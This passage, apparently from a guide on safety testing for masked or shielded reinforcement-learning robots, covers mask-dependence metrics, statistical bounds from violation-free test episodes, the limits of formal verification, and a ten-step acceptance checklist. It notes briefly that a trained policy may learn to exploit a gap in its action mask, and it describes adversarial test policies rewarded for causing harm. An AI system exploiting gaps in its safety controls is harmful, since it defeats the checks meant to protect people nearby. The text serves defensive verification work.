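$$u(s)=\sum_{a\in D}\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the unmasked policy and $D$ the set of disallowed actions in state $s$. $u(s)$ measures how much the system depends on the mask in that state. If $u(s)$ is 0.4 and the mask fails for one step, the robot takes a disallowed action with probability 0.4. Testers can use high values to choose which states to examine first. The highest values matter more than the average, because a mean of 0.01 may come from a policy that is nearly certain to choose a disallowed action in one state out of a hundred.

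It is much harder to say what a low value means. As Lassoued and colleagues point out, masking sends no gradient to a disallowed action's logit, so training punishes an allowed action with a bad result more than one that the mask excludes. Suppose four directions start with logits of 0, the mask disallows south, and each direction has its own separate weight for this state. Training raises north by 2 and lowers east and west by 1 each. Without the mask, the probabilities would be

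| Direction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| East | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| West | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| South (disallowed) | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The probability of south has fallen by more than half only because north rose. The policy has learned nothing about south, which is now the second most likely direction, ahead of two safe ones. In a real network, the disallowed logit can also move either way, because other states share the same weights. A falling $u(s)$ is therefore no evidence that the policy has learned to avoid disallowed actions.

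Running the policy without its mask in a simulator gives a more direct answer. When Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield after their online shielding experiments, the policies trained with it caused more violations than conventionally trained ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* reports a better result when the shield is switched off gradually, so that the agent can learn to imitate the shield. The paper suggests this for cases where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not safety-critical. Where people could be hurt, the unmasked test is useful only for finding out how bad a failure would be.

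If the system also has a network that predicts which actions are valid, the cases where its predictions differ from the mask are worth logging. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest inspecting these cases before deployment to find errors in the predictor, though some may come from errors in the mask.

### What clean test episodes prove

Suppose a system completes $N$ independent test episodes without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per episode is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

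$$(1-p)^N=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After 10,000 episodes without a violation, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is 0.0003 per episode. A fleet of robots that completes 1,000 deliveries a day could still cause about two violations a week at that rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million episodes without a violation.

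Only episodes in which a violation could have occurred count towards the bound. If the robot came near people in only 200 of the 10,000 episodes, the bound for deliveries near people is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. The episodes also have to be independent. If they consist of 1,000 runs in each of ten warehouse layouts, and a violation depends mainly on the layout, the tester has ten independent trials. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of layouts with violations.

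Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A system with a true violation rate of 0.0003 per episode has a 5 per cent chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a violation. If a team tests 20 versions with that rate, at least one has a 64 per cent chance of passing. After changing the system, the team has to restart the count with new episodes.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of the test episodes take place at night, when poor light raises the violation rate to 2 per cent, and there are no violations during the day. The 100 night episodes have a 13 per cent chance of producing no violations. If the warehouse then moves all deliveries to the night, the true rate is 2 per cent, about 67 times the bound. More daytime testing would not have revealed the problem. Further training also changes the conditions, because the policy may learn to use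 a gap in the mask that it had previously ignored.

Moving from simulation to a real site is the largest change, and there is little published evidence about how it affects masks. Krasowski and colleagues list ten masking studies by application and mark none as including physical experiments.

### What formal verification adds

A proof covers every state in the model, including those that ten million test episodes would never reach. It can therefore show that, within the model, the check is correct and the set is closed (the second and third conditions). It can't show that the model matches the warehouse, that the sensors work or that the evaluation code uses the mask, so those conditions still need tests.

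The size of the environment limits what engineers can prove. According to Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Each detail that engineers leave out to shrink the model adds another assumption to test.

A proof that bounds the probability of a violation also guarantees less than a proof that violations are impossible. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground beside lava, with shields that allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001 per action. Both groups still had a few violations during training. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava, so its reward curve would have been a poor measure of its safety.

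### Acceptance checklist

The order matters, because the early steps are cheap and a fault found late can invalidate the expensive test in step 8.

1. **Write down the claim.** State the rule, the harm it should prevent, the highest tolerable rate of harm, and the limits on delay, sensor error and other people's speed.
2. **Check the mask against the model.** A separate program or a proof must confirm that the safe set is closed and that no allowed action leaves it.
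3. **Look for paths around the mask.** With only "stop" allowed, no other command may reach the motors in any mode.
4. **Force an empty allowed set.** The right fallback must start in time, and the log must show it.
5. **Replay recorded data.** Every recorded transition must be one that the model allows.
6. **Inject faults.** Delays, sensor errors and actuator faults within the stated limits must not cause a violation, and larger ones must trigger the fallback.
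7. **Attack the system.** A policy that earns reward for causing harm, in single steps or over long episodes, must fail to cause any.
8. **Freeze the system and count.** For a tolerable rate $p$, run at least $3/p$ new, independent episodes under the intended conditions, with no violations.
9. **Remove the mask in simulation.** If the resulting harm would be severe, add a second safeguard that does not share the mask's sensors or code.
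10. **Keep logging after release.** An empty allowed set, a disallowed action at the motors or a transition outside the model should stop the system until somebody has found the cause. Any change to the policy, mask, hardware or site means repeating the steps it affects, including the count in step 8.
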